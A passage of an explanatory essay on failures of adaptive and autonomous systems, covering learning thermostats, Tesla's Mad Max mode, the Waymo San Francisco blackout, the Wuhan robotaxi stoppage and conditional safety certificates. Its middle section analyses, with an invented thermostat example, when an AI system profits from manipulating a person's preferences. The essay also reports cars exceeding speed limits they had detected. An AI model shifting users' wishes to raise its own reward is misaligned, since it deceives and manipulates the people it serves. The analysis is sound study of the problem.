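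The motion sensor caused misreadings too. A man working at home got warm and found the house at about 80°F (27°C), because the Nest had registered him as out. He switched the feature off, but for the next six hours he still walked past the thermostat once an hour to make sure it detected him. A week later he regretted switching it off, because the air conditioning had run all day while he was away. Four of the ten diary households wasted energy because the Nest failed to detect that people had left.

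Some participants changed their behaviour once they had a theory of how the Nest learned. One looked at his schedule after a week of playing with the dial, found it "all over the map", erased it, and then made no more than three changes a day. That helped him, but the Nest was now inferring his preferences from behaviour he had changed because of how he thought it learned. Later he deleted some temporary settings it had stored, the learning seemed to stop, and he assumed this was his fault.

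Nine participants, many of whom kept regular schedules, said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, while eight said it learned badly. We can't conclude much about thermostats in general from these numbers, because 18 of the 19 main users were men, most participants were well off and good with technology, and the software dates from 2012. The underlying difficulty probably remains in newer software. Yang and Newman think better sensors would supply some of the missing context, such as whether guests are present, but that some routines are unstable and some events are too rare to form a pattern.

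### Too quick or too slow

An obvious way to stop a thermostat from learning exceptions is to make it wait for more evidence. It then takes longer to respond to lasting changes. Suppose that each day it moves its estimate of the preferred temperature a fraction *a* of the way towards whatever the resident sets:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (today's setting − old estimate)

The estimate starts at 19°C. In one house, the feverish resident from the earlier example sets the temperature to 23°C for three days. In another, the resident sets it to 23°C and keeps it there, perhaps because of a new baby.

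| | Quick learner (a = 0.2) | Slow learner (a = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after three days of fever | 21.0°C | 19.6°C |
| Days until the estimate is within 0.5°C of a lasting change | 10 | 41 |

The fast-learning thermostat is two degrees off when the fever ends, and the slow one takes about six weeks to adjust to the baby. No value of *a* suits both houses, because their data are identical for the first three days. A more sophisticated algorithm has the same problem unless it also uses information from a source other than the dial. Some of Yang and Newman's participants thought the Nest learned too quickly, while another called it "arrogant" because it did not keep to the temperature chosen for that evening.

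*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports data from two field experiments in California on how often people depart from a schedule. The researchers randomly assigned 1,385 volunteer households either to receive a Honeywell smart thermostat or to keep their existing one, and followed their energy use for 18 months. Residents could program the new thermostat and control it remotely, but Brandon and colleagues do not describe it as learning their preferences.

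Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. In the experiments, electricity use fell by 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.70%, and neither change was statistically significant. Overrides seem to be the main reason, since households overrode their scheduled temperature nearly 1.7 times a day on average, usually to settings that used more energy. Brandon and colleagues reproduced the predicted savings when they looked only at households that chose efficient settings. They caution against a causal reading, since those households may have differed from the rest in other ways.

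People had set the schedules themselves and still overrode them once or twice a day. If the thermostats did no learning, a bad learning algorithm cannot explain these overrides. A learning thermostat in such a home would receive about 12 overrides a week and need to select which ones to add to its schedule. If it added them all, the schedule would drift towards higher energy use. Several of Yang and Newman's participants described something like this. The Nest had added adjustments they made for comfort to its schedule, although most of them had expected it to save energy.

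These people may not have changed their minds. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, with immediate wants at one level and practical goals, identity and values at others. A resident can want to burn less gas this winter and also want the bedroom warmer right now. A thermostat that tracks the dial closely will follow the immediate want, and making it learn faster won't help the resident burn less gas.

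### Changing the person instead of the temperature

A system can also change what a person wants so that it matches what the system provides. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes mathematically when a system has an incentive to do this.

They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that makes a series of decisions. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward function that scores each step. The best policy, meaning rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total score. This assumes that the scoring never changes. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption and define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process as

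M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states of the world.
- Θ is the set of states a person's mind can be in, covering preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ in Θ is one such state.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives to that step.

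Because T covers the person as well as the world, an action can change both the outcome and the preferences used to judge it. "The best policy" then has no definite meaning until someone decides which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ that could arise.

Suppose a resident likes the house at 21°C. The thermostat chooses one of two plans and follows it for three days. It can keep the house at 21°C, or keep it cooler and send messages praising thrifty neighbours. Under the second plan, the resident dislikes the first day but wants a cool house from the second day on.

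| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, scored by the original wish | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Nudging, scored by the wish held that day | 4 | 14 | 14 | 32 |
| Nudging, scored by the original wish | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Over three days, a system that adds up the resident's satisfaction day by day will nudge, because nudging scores 32 points and serving scores 30. Over two days it would serve, because serving scores 20 and nudging scores 18. Each day after the third adds 4 points to the nudge's lead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible wishes and no way back to the first. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

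Adding up satisfaction like this is one of eight notions of alignment that they compare. Applying all eight to the example takes a few more numbers. Suppose that under the changed wish, the first day of nudging would also score 14, and each day of serving would score 5. If the thermostat does nothing, it holds 19°C and the resident's wish stays the same. Each day at 19°C scores 6 under the original wish and 12 under the changed one.

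| Notion of alignment | Whose scores count | Choice here | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each day's wish scores that day | Nudge, 32 to 30 | Often rewards influence |
| Final reward | The last wish scores every day | Nudge, 42 to 30 | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The first wish scores every day | Serve, 30 to 8 | Can lock people into old wishes |
| Natural shifts reward | The wishes the person would have had without the system | Serve, 30 to 8 | Gives up on helping people improve on those wishes |
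| Constrained real-time reward | Each day's wish, with influence forbidden | Serve | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Today's wish, for today only | Serve, 10 to 4 | Cannot take later harm into account |
| Privileged reward | One wish that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every possible wish must rate the plan at least as high as inaction | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

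ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' proposals, combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". It rules out the nudge because, under the original wish, the nudge scores 8 and doing nothing scores 18. It also rules out serving the resident because, under the changed wish, that would score 15 and doing nothing would score 36. The resident therefore stays at 19°C because of a wish that nobody holds or would hold unless the thermostat created it.

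Four of the eight notions serve the resident here, but each of them does badly in other cases. Initial reward would keep heating the house to 21°C for a resident who has grown old and now feels the cold. It can even favour influence, as in an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. The policy that scores best by his initial wish is to push him into poetry and keep him there. Natural shifts reward can fail in the same example. Myopic reward favours clickbait, which gets clicks today but loses trust later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

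Their examples are as artificial as the thermostat above. They prove that each notion can fail, but they don't show how often real products manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues also assume the system has full information about what people want and how its actions will change that, which no thermostat has. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect information.

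The scores don't show whether the nudge is manipulation. Many people would approve of a thermostat that got them used to a cooler house and a smaller gas bill, but few would approve if it used the same methods to sell them a more expensive heating plan, even though the scores could be identical in both cases. Carroll and colleagues note that the right objective may be impossible to identify from the mathematics alone. Real thermostats already try to encourage people to save energy. The ones in Brandon and colleagues' experiments presented residents' temperature settings in terms of social norms, a method that has reduced household energy use elsewhere, but they produced no detectable saving. This attempt at influence, at least, appears to have been weak.

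### A driver in a hurry

A badly adapted thermostat mostly inconveniences the people who live with it. With a car, much of the risk falls on people who never chose its settings. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the owner's manual for its driver-assistance system, lists five speed profiles:

- Sloth, the default, drives below the speed limit.
- Chill keeps to slower lanes and makes few lane changes.
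- Standard matches the flow of traffic.
- Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often.
- Mad Max goes further than Hurry in both respects.

Tesla released its Mad Max driving profile in October 2025. The release notes, copied in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, say that a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed, that this speed may differ from the legal limit, and that the driver is responsible for it at all times. Before this update, drivers used the scroll wheel on the steering wheel to set exactly how far above the limit the car could go. The scroll wheel now switches between profiles. Larry's World's *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* reports that users can change the mode but not the maximum speed.

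The car shares the Nest's problem to a small degree, because it keeps the last profile as the default for the next drive. A driver who picks Mad Max once, when late for a flight, will get it again on the way to the supermarket unless they change it. But the main problem with Mad Max is that the car correctly reads the driver's wish to go faster and acts on it.

Driving five miles at 45 mph instead of 35 saves just under two minutes, but it increases braking distance by about 65%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If a child steps out and cars at these two speeds brake equally hard from the same point, the faster car is still going about 28 mph where the slower one stops. The driver saves time, but the child bears most of the added risk. Drivers have reported their cars exceeding the limit by much more than 10 mph. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode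 After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* quotes one whose car was going 65 mph in a 35 mph zone while highlighting the limit on its screen. If that account is right, the software had detected the limit and still did not keep to it.

NHTSA asked Tesla for information about Mad Max mode within days of its release, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) quotes the agency as saying, "The human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". NHTSA had already opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas over 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In a December letter about that investigation, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla about red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railroad crossings, but did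 not mention speed limits or Mad Max.

Holding the driver responsible determines who gets the ticket. *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* (Richman, 2026) describes a driver in Colorado who blamed Full Self-Driving for his speeding, and advises others not to try that excuse. The driver's responsibility helps protect the child only if the driver notices the speed, objects to it and has time to act. A driver who chose Mad Max may well notice the speed and not object. In its December letter, NHTSA at least addresses timing by asking Tesla whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash.

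More recent complaints about Full Self-Driving's speed come from Europe. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes a Belgian road-safety group's tests around Brussels. The group found that the system exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones it drove through and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal.

An automated system drives a robotaxi, so it is harder to identify a responsible human driver. In October, NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition's evidence is three links to video footage, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether the allegation merits an investigation.

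### What the remedies cost

One remedy is for the system to ask users before it adapts. Yang and Newman suggest a version that takes less effort, in which the system learns from ordinary behaviour by default and users flag only the exceptions. The man with the pregnant daughter could have pressed a button marked "just for now". Answering questions takes attention, however. A thermostat that asked about every override in Brandon and colleagues' homes would ask each household about 620 questions a year, and it may be one of dozens of devices with questions. It should probably ask only when a mistake would matter. If a wrong schedule entry is five times as annoying as a question, asking is worthwhile only when the thermostat has at least a 20% chance of guessing wrong.

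Asking users also has limits. Yang and Newman point out that a user may not know at the time whether a change is an exception, and that it is unclear when to ask afterwards. The wording of the question can affect the answer too. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although both described the same outcome. Similarly, a thermostat that asks "Keep your new energy-saving temperature?" nudges the user to say yes. And asking the driver doesn't protect people outside the car, because the driver in a hurry will approve the change.

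A limit that learning and personal settings cannot change is more useful for people whose preferences the system never collects, provided that something in the system enforces it. The car could treat the posted speed as a ceiling in every profile, and a thermostat could keep the house from falling below 16°C whatever it has inferred. But a fixed limit will sometimes be wrong. A driver taking an injured passenger to hospital has a good reason to speed, and a car that holds to the limit while everyone else is going 15 mph faster may create a hazard. The limit also depends on information, such as whether a school zone is active at that hour. And it has no effect on changes that stay within it, such as the nudge in the example, which never takes the house near 16°C.

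If people can easily undo what a system has learned, they can correct mistakes that neither questions nor limits have caught. The Nest let users edit its schedule, and many were content to do so, but they couldn't reliably predict how an edit would affect later learning. A better design might let them remove one learned habit, or restore last month's schedule, without disturbing the rest. But the system would then have to keep a long record of when people were at home and what they did there, which is a privacy risk in a connected device.

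Reversal also works only if someone wants it. By the second day of the nudge, the resident scores the cool house at 14 and has no reason to press "undo". Some people would prefer not to have an undo option at all. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If reversal is easy, her first instruction was useless. A driver can switch Mad Max off in a second, but that doesn't undo a collision.

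Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose the more radical change of no longer treating preferences as the target. They argue that a system should instead meet the normative standards of its role, such as those people expect of a good assistant. By their account, a good assistant does not assume it knows for certain what somebody wants, or apply a preference from one situation to another without good reason. It lets a person's values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse a request that would harm others. Preferences still matter as information about how to help.

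This fits the driver in a hurry better than any of the eight notions in the table, all of which score outcomes by one person's wishes. A good taxi driver whose passenger is late will take the quickest route but refuse to drive 65 in a 35 zone. The case is weaker for thermostats. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that matching preferences is adequate for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value for another, and trading comfort against gas use is arguably such a task.

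Role standards require people to agree on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards, which for a driving profile would include pedestrians, cyclists and parents near schools as well as Tesla's customers. Negotiation is slow, and the result may still be too vague to program. For example, a rule against manipulating the resident leaves open whether praising thrifty neighbours counts as manipulation. Speed limits already give carmakers a public standard to build in, but thermostat makers have no comparable standard for how far they may go in changing what a household wants.

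## What goes wrong when it depends on other systems?

A robotaxi that stops at a dark traffic light and waits for advice has probably done nothing dangerous, but several hundred doing so in the same hour can block ambulances. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, explain why testing each unit separately cannot rule this out. Safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings, so a combination of safe systems is not necessarily safe. The maker of one unit can guarantee the safety of only that unit, and only while its assumptions about the others hold.

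Those assumptions can fail when the machines share a service, such as a mobile network or a team of remote helpers, that cannot serve them all at once. Machines with identical software may also respond the same way to an unusual situation at the same time. Unrelated machines may send conflicting commands to one device, or to devices in the same room.

### Why averages hide a common cause

A fleet's average failure rate can hide the risk of a common-cause failure, which stops many cars at once. Suppose two companies each run 1,000 robotaxis, and each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck in the road on a given evening. In the first fleet the cars get stuck independently, so usually one car or none is stuck, and six or more are stuck on only about one evening in 1,700. In the second fleet cars never get stuck individually, but a server failure stops all of them about one evening in 1,000.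 Both fleets average one stuck car per evening, so a regulator who looked only at the rate per car could not distinguish them.

Shared causes of failure also make backups less useful than they look. Suppose a car can use two mobile networks, each of which is down 0.1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down for about 30 seconds a year. If 5% of each network's downtime comes from events that also take down the other, such as power cuts, the time both are down rises to about 27 minutes a year. Much of that time would fall during power cuts, when traffic lights are dark and the car is most likely to need help.

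### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Of these, 829 drove in the blacked-out area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first asks remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for an answer. Remote assistance advises the car but does not drive it. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post published three days after the blackout, the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

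The times below come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. One is by Waymo (2026), and the other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Traffic lights begin to go dark; by Waymo's account, its cars have no notable trouble for some hours |
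| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew's route; at 5:53 they are still on hold |
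| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in the affected area, and over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The figure counts stops, about two for each car, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The company at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, and according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, it later declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

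The city's records are also incomplete, because staff were busy with the emergency. They show 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transit, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. First responders documented moving stopped cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of only two. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The blackout left more streets blocked on a day when the city's 911 operators received about 40% more calls than average.

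Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the helpers. Waymo says the connection worked but the helpers could not keep up with a spike in requests. A high share of the stops ended with the car driving on, which fits Waymo's account, although a patchy connection could have produced the same pattern. Koopman, the engineer who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

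Suspending the service did not clear the streets, probably because a car has to cross more intersections with dark traffic lights to reach a parking space or a depot. Waymo could have acted sooner. According to The Voice of San Francisco, its staff told the supervisors that they had not cancelled trips immediately because their protocol was to get riders to their destinations. They also said that the power company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

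### How a queue strands a fleet

Waymo has not published how many requests its helpers received, but an invented example shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis are driving through a blackout and each meets a dark traffic signal every five minutes, which makes 200 encounters a minute. If the cars ask for help at 5% of them, the helpers receive 10 requests a minute. Twenty helpers who each clear one request a minute can handle twice that many.

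If the evening gets darker, traffic gets worse, and the cars ask at 25% of the signals, the helpers receive 50 requests a minute and fall behind by 30 a minute. The backlog grows more slowly as more cars stop, because a waiting car meets no new signals. When W cars are stopped, the others make 0.05 × (1,000 − W) requests a minute. When W reaches 600, this rate falls to the 20 a minute that the helpers can clear, and the backlog stops growing. There are then 600 cars stopped in the street, and each waits half an hour for an answer.

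| Share of signals where a car asks | Helpers | Cars stopped after 10 minutes | Cars stopped once the number levels off | Length of each stop by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1 minute |
| 12% | 20 | about 45 | about 170 | 8 minutes |
| 25% | 20 | about 240 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 25% | 40 | about 95 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 25% | 20, each needing two minutes per request | about 315 | 800 | 80 minutes |

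With 20 helpers, stops are short until the cars ask for help at more than 10% of the signals, so a company whose cars had only ever asked at 5% would have no record of a problem. A car that asks a question out of caution makes the queue worse. The question may be reasonable for that car, but it takes a minute of a helper's time that another car needs.

The last row shows why a backlog can make itself worse. Helpers may take longer to answer each request when the camera image shows a jammed intersection, and slower answers jam more intersections. Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suspected something similar soon after the blackout. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that poor handling of the queue can cause far longer delays than the shortage of helpers alone would explain.

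Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which helpers answer the cars' requests matters. If five cars are in a row and the front one asked last, a helper who takes requests in order of arrival will clear four cars that cannot move before reaching the one blocking them. The system has to know which car is blocking which, and Smith doubts that it can if it treats every car as independent.

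Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. The second measure has the larger effect in the example. Reducing the share from 25% to 8% clears the backlog with the original 20 helpers, while doubling the helpers still leaves 200 cars stopped. But cars that ask less often also cross more intersections without a human check, although helpers make mistakes too. The mark is itself a shared service, so if staff mark the wrong area, every car there receives the same wrong information.

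Staffing still matters because software changes won't eliminate every call. Waymo told the supervisors in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. It did not say how many it would add in an emergency. A California law passed in 2024 gave robotaxi companies until July 1, 2026 to staff a line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. A company that meets this requirement on ordinary days could still miss it in the next blackout.

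### The Wuhan stoppage

Baidu, a Chinese technology company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. On the evening of March 31, 2026, many of its cars stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. The police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Baidu had hundreds of cars operating in the city, so the fault may not have affected all of them.

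*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an interview with Lu, a passenger whose robotaxi stopped on an elevated ring road. A trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Lu could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the fast traffic. After about half an hour, a recorded message gave a "network issue" as the cause. Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

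The cause is still not public. The police said only that they suspected a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) quoted analysts who suggested that trouble with the link or the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop" whose designers had not allowed for so many cars stopping at once. Some later commentary treats the broken link as established, but neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause by late July. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu still had not explained it.

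So many cars stopping on one evening is strong evidence of a common cause, which could have been a lost link, a wrong message from a server or a faulty update. Lu's car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded, so it could still drive and may have been waiting for permission. If so, the fallback depended on the connection that had failed.

In San Francisco the helpers fell behind over about an hour, which left some time to pause the service. The Wuhan cars seem to have stopped with little or no warning, and extra helpers would have been useless if the cars could not reach them. A car that loses its link needs to be able to leave the traffic lane on its own. China's draft national safety standard for automated driving requires the car's local system to find a reasonable response when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 数智研究社's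 *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the stoppage.

The stoppage also held up Baidu's competitors. Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported in late April, citing unnamed sources, that regulators had stopped issuing new licences for cars that drive without human intervention. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new trials or enter new cities, and local governments had to review their own programmes. Two competitors, Pony AI and WeRide, said their existing services were running normally.

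The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that the review had ended in late June and that some cities had begun issuing permits again. By August, people could book Baidu's cars in parts of Wuhan, mostly away from the busy centre. The findings are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the repair addresses the cause or whether other fleets have the same weakness.

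### A heater and a window

The robotaxis in these two cities shared an operator and its software. Devices in a home often come from different makers, and the person who combines them may be the only one who knows they are in the same room.

Suppose a household has one rule that turns on the heater when the living room gets cold and another that opens a motorised ground-floor window when the room gets too warm. Each rule is harmless alone, but if the heater overheats the room while nobody is at home, the window opens and a burglar can climb in. The two programs affect each other through the room's temperature and exchange no messages, so checking the network traffic between them would not reveal the interaction.

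Wenbo Ding and Hongxin Hu looked for such hidden connections in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (2018). They analysed 185 official apps for Samsung's SmartThings home system, worked out which physical conditions each app senses or changes, and linked the apps into chains in which one app's effect triggers another. They found 162 interactions between apps and rated 37 (23%) as highly risky.

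These figures describe what could happen if people installed the apps together, not how often homes suffer harm. Two apps can interact this way only if a household has both and the devices are close enough to affect each other. Searching by hand would still be hard, because 185 apps can form 17,020 pairs, not counting longer chains or each household's settings.

Other rules conflict more directly. One might open a water valve to feed the sprinklers when a sensor detects smoke, while another closes the same valve when the floor gets wet. In a fire, the sprinklers wet the floor and the second rule shuts them off. Giving the fire rule priority solves this, but only if some system in the house can read both rules and is authorized to rank them.

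### Certificates with conditions

Factories and farms have the same problem with heavier machines. A farmer may connect a tractor from one manufacturer to a baler from another and a sensor from a third. None of the three companies can test every combination before sale. Schneider and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, propose leaving part of the safety check until the machines are connected.

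An ordinary safety certificate states that a machine is safe under fixed assumptions, whereas a conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, lists several guarantees, each with the conditions that other machines or the surroundings must meet for it to hold. Engineers write the ConSert during development from a full safety argument, and independent experts check it by hand. The machine carries a simplified version in its software and evaluates it during use.

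In Schneider and colleagues' example, a round baler takes control of the tractor that pulls it and sets the speed and steering. It may use a scanner that measures the row of cut hay ahead. One hazard is that the tractor accelerates when it should not. The farm machinery makers are assumed to have agreed that the company behind the baling application is responsible for the whole combination, so the baler's certificate has to cover causes inside the tractor and the scanner as well. With invented figures, it might look like this:

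| Tractor guarantees | Scanner guarantees | Baler then guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| It stops an unwanted acceleration within 0.2 seconds | Row position correct to 10 cm | Safe automatic baling at up to 12 km/h |
| It stops an unwanted acceleration within 0.5 seconds | Row position correct to 10 cm | Safe automatic baling at up to 6 km/h |
| Anything less, or no answer | Any | No automatic control; the farmer drives |

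The check runs from the bottom up. The tractor and the scanner first work out what they can currently guarantee and pass this to the baler. The baler finds the best row whose requirements are all met and sets its top speed accordingly. If the tractor's brakes deteriorate and its guarantee weakens from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, the baler slows to 6 km/h. The logic uses only "and", "or" and "not", so engineers can check it with conventional methods.

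Having one machine in charge also helps with conflicting commands. Schneider and colleagues want cooperating systems to form a temporary hierarchy, in which one system directs the others and takes responsibility for the result. In a home, such a coordinator could at least rank the sprinkler rule above the leak rule. However, it would need a description of what each device does to the room, which most household devices don't provide.

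Conditional certificates are part of a scheme that Schneider and colleagues call dynamic risk management. It adds safety to the loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution that self-adjusting machines already use. The certificates address what the machines can still do safely. A separate assessment estimates how dangerous the current situation is, since a weak brake matters less in an empty field than in a farmyard with children. The planner then sets limits on factors such as speed or distance. One prototype assesses risk with a Bayesian network, a model that links road layout, weather and other people's likely behaviour to the probability of harm.

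Much of the benefit of sharing information is better performance. Without information about its partners, a machine has to assume the worst about them, which may mean moving very slowly or not cooperating at all. With reliable information, it can go faster at the same level of risk. But it gives up a safety margin to do so, and its safety then depends on the information it receives from another machine.

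### When a guarantee is false or the link drops

Suppose the tractor's self-diagnosis has missed a worn valve. The tractor guarantees that it can stop an unwanted acceleration within 0.2 seconds, but it now needs 0.5. The baler evaluates its certificate correctly and permits 12 km/h. At that speed the tractor travels an extra metre before it reacts, enough to hit a person standing close by. The hierarchy has passed one component's error upwards as a guarantee for the whole combination.

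A digital signature would not help, because it proves only who issued the statement, not that it is true. The experts who approved the certificate checked the design and could not have known about the valve. It would be safer for the baler to measure how the tractor responds to commands and withdraw its own guarantee if the response is late. This works only if the measurement does not come from the same faulty tractor sensor. Schneider and colleagues also keep simple conventional safeguards as a last layer of defence, though they expect the more advanced layers to make these almost unnecessary.

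A lost link is easier to handle because the receiver can notice it. Engineers often treat the network as an untrusted "black channel". They number and time-stamp each message and add a checksum, so that the receiving machine can detect missing, late or corrupted messages. Suppose the tractor renews its guarantee every 0.1 seconds. After three missed messages, the baler cancels the guarantee, falls back to the last row of its certificate and gives up control. Until then, it relies on old information for up to about 0.3 seconds. At 12 km/h the tractor moves another metre in that time, which the designers have to include in the safety margin.

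That last row must be safe without help from the other machines. Handing control back to the farmer is safe only if the farmer is alert and in the seat. A robotaxi's last row might be to drive to a legal parking space using its own sensors and stored map. A car whose last row is "stop and ask" has no fallback when the link is down, and if a thousand cars share the link, they will all reach that row at once when it fails.

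A conditional certificate could have exposed this dependence in San Francisco. Suppose the certificate let a car keep taking passengers in a blackout only while helpers answered within 30 seconds. In the queue example, helpers miss that limit within the first minute or so, while hundreds of cars are still moving. The operator could then stop accepting trips and send cars to park long before 600 of them were stuck. The cars would still have to cross intersections without working traffic lights on the way, so they would need permission to do so without asking helpers.

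A certificate can only include conditions that its writers thought of. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their method turns an unknown situation into a list of foreseen variants, and describe dynamic risk management as a vision with many parts still under research. Their examples show that the logic works, but they report no accident figures from machines in commercial use. For robotaxis, at least, that list should include a large power cut. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that "California loses power all the time", while Waymo called the December blackout a "novel challenge".

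## What goes wrong around people?

People have three roles around autonomous machines. Some share the machine's space, like a road crew or a child crossing the street, and the software has to detect them and predict where they will go. Others direct the machine, like a police officer waving traffic through a junction, and the software has to recognise the signal as a command and work out how long it applies. Others, like a remote assistant or a driver behind the wheel, are there to help when the software cannot handle a situation. When that help fails, the cause is often that the designers assumed these people would be paying attention and would understand the situation.

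### Closed freeway lanes

Freeway drivers rarely have to look out for people on foot, but construction zones put workers on the road, often with only cones and signs between them and the traffic. In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past such cones and signs.

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. Its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes its cars entering freeway construction zones the next spring. On April 11, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and five more such cases followed on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again,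 this time until it had found and addressed the causes.

Waymo said its software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better sensors could help with the first problem but not the second, because a car may detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid another hazard. The remedy therefore improved recognition, changed the priorities, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in a construction zone. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and had updated all those capable of driverless operation by June 29.

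According to the filing, freeway operations began to resume on June 25. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July. Both dates could be right if the cars first drove without passengers.

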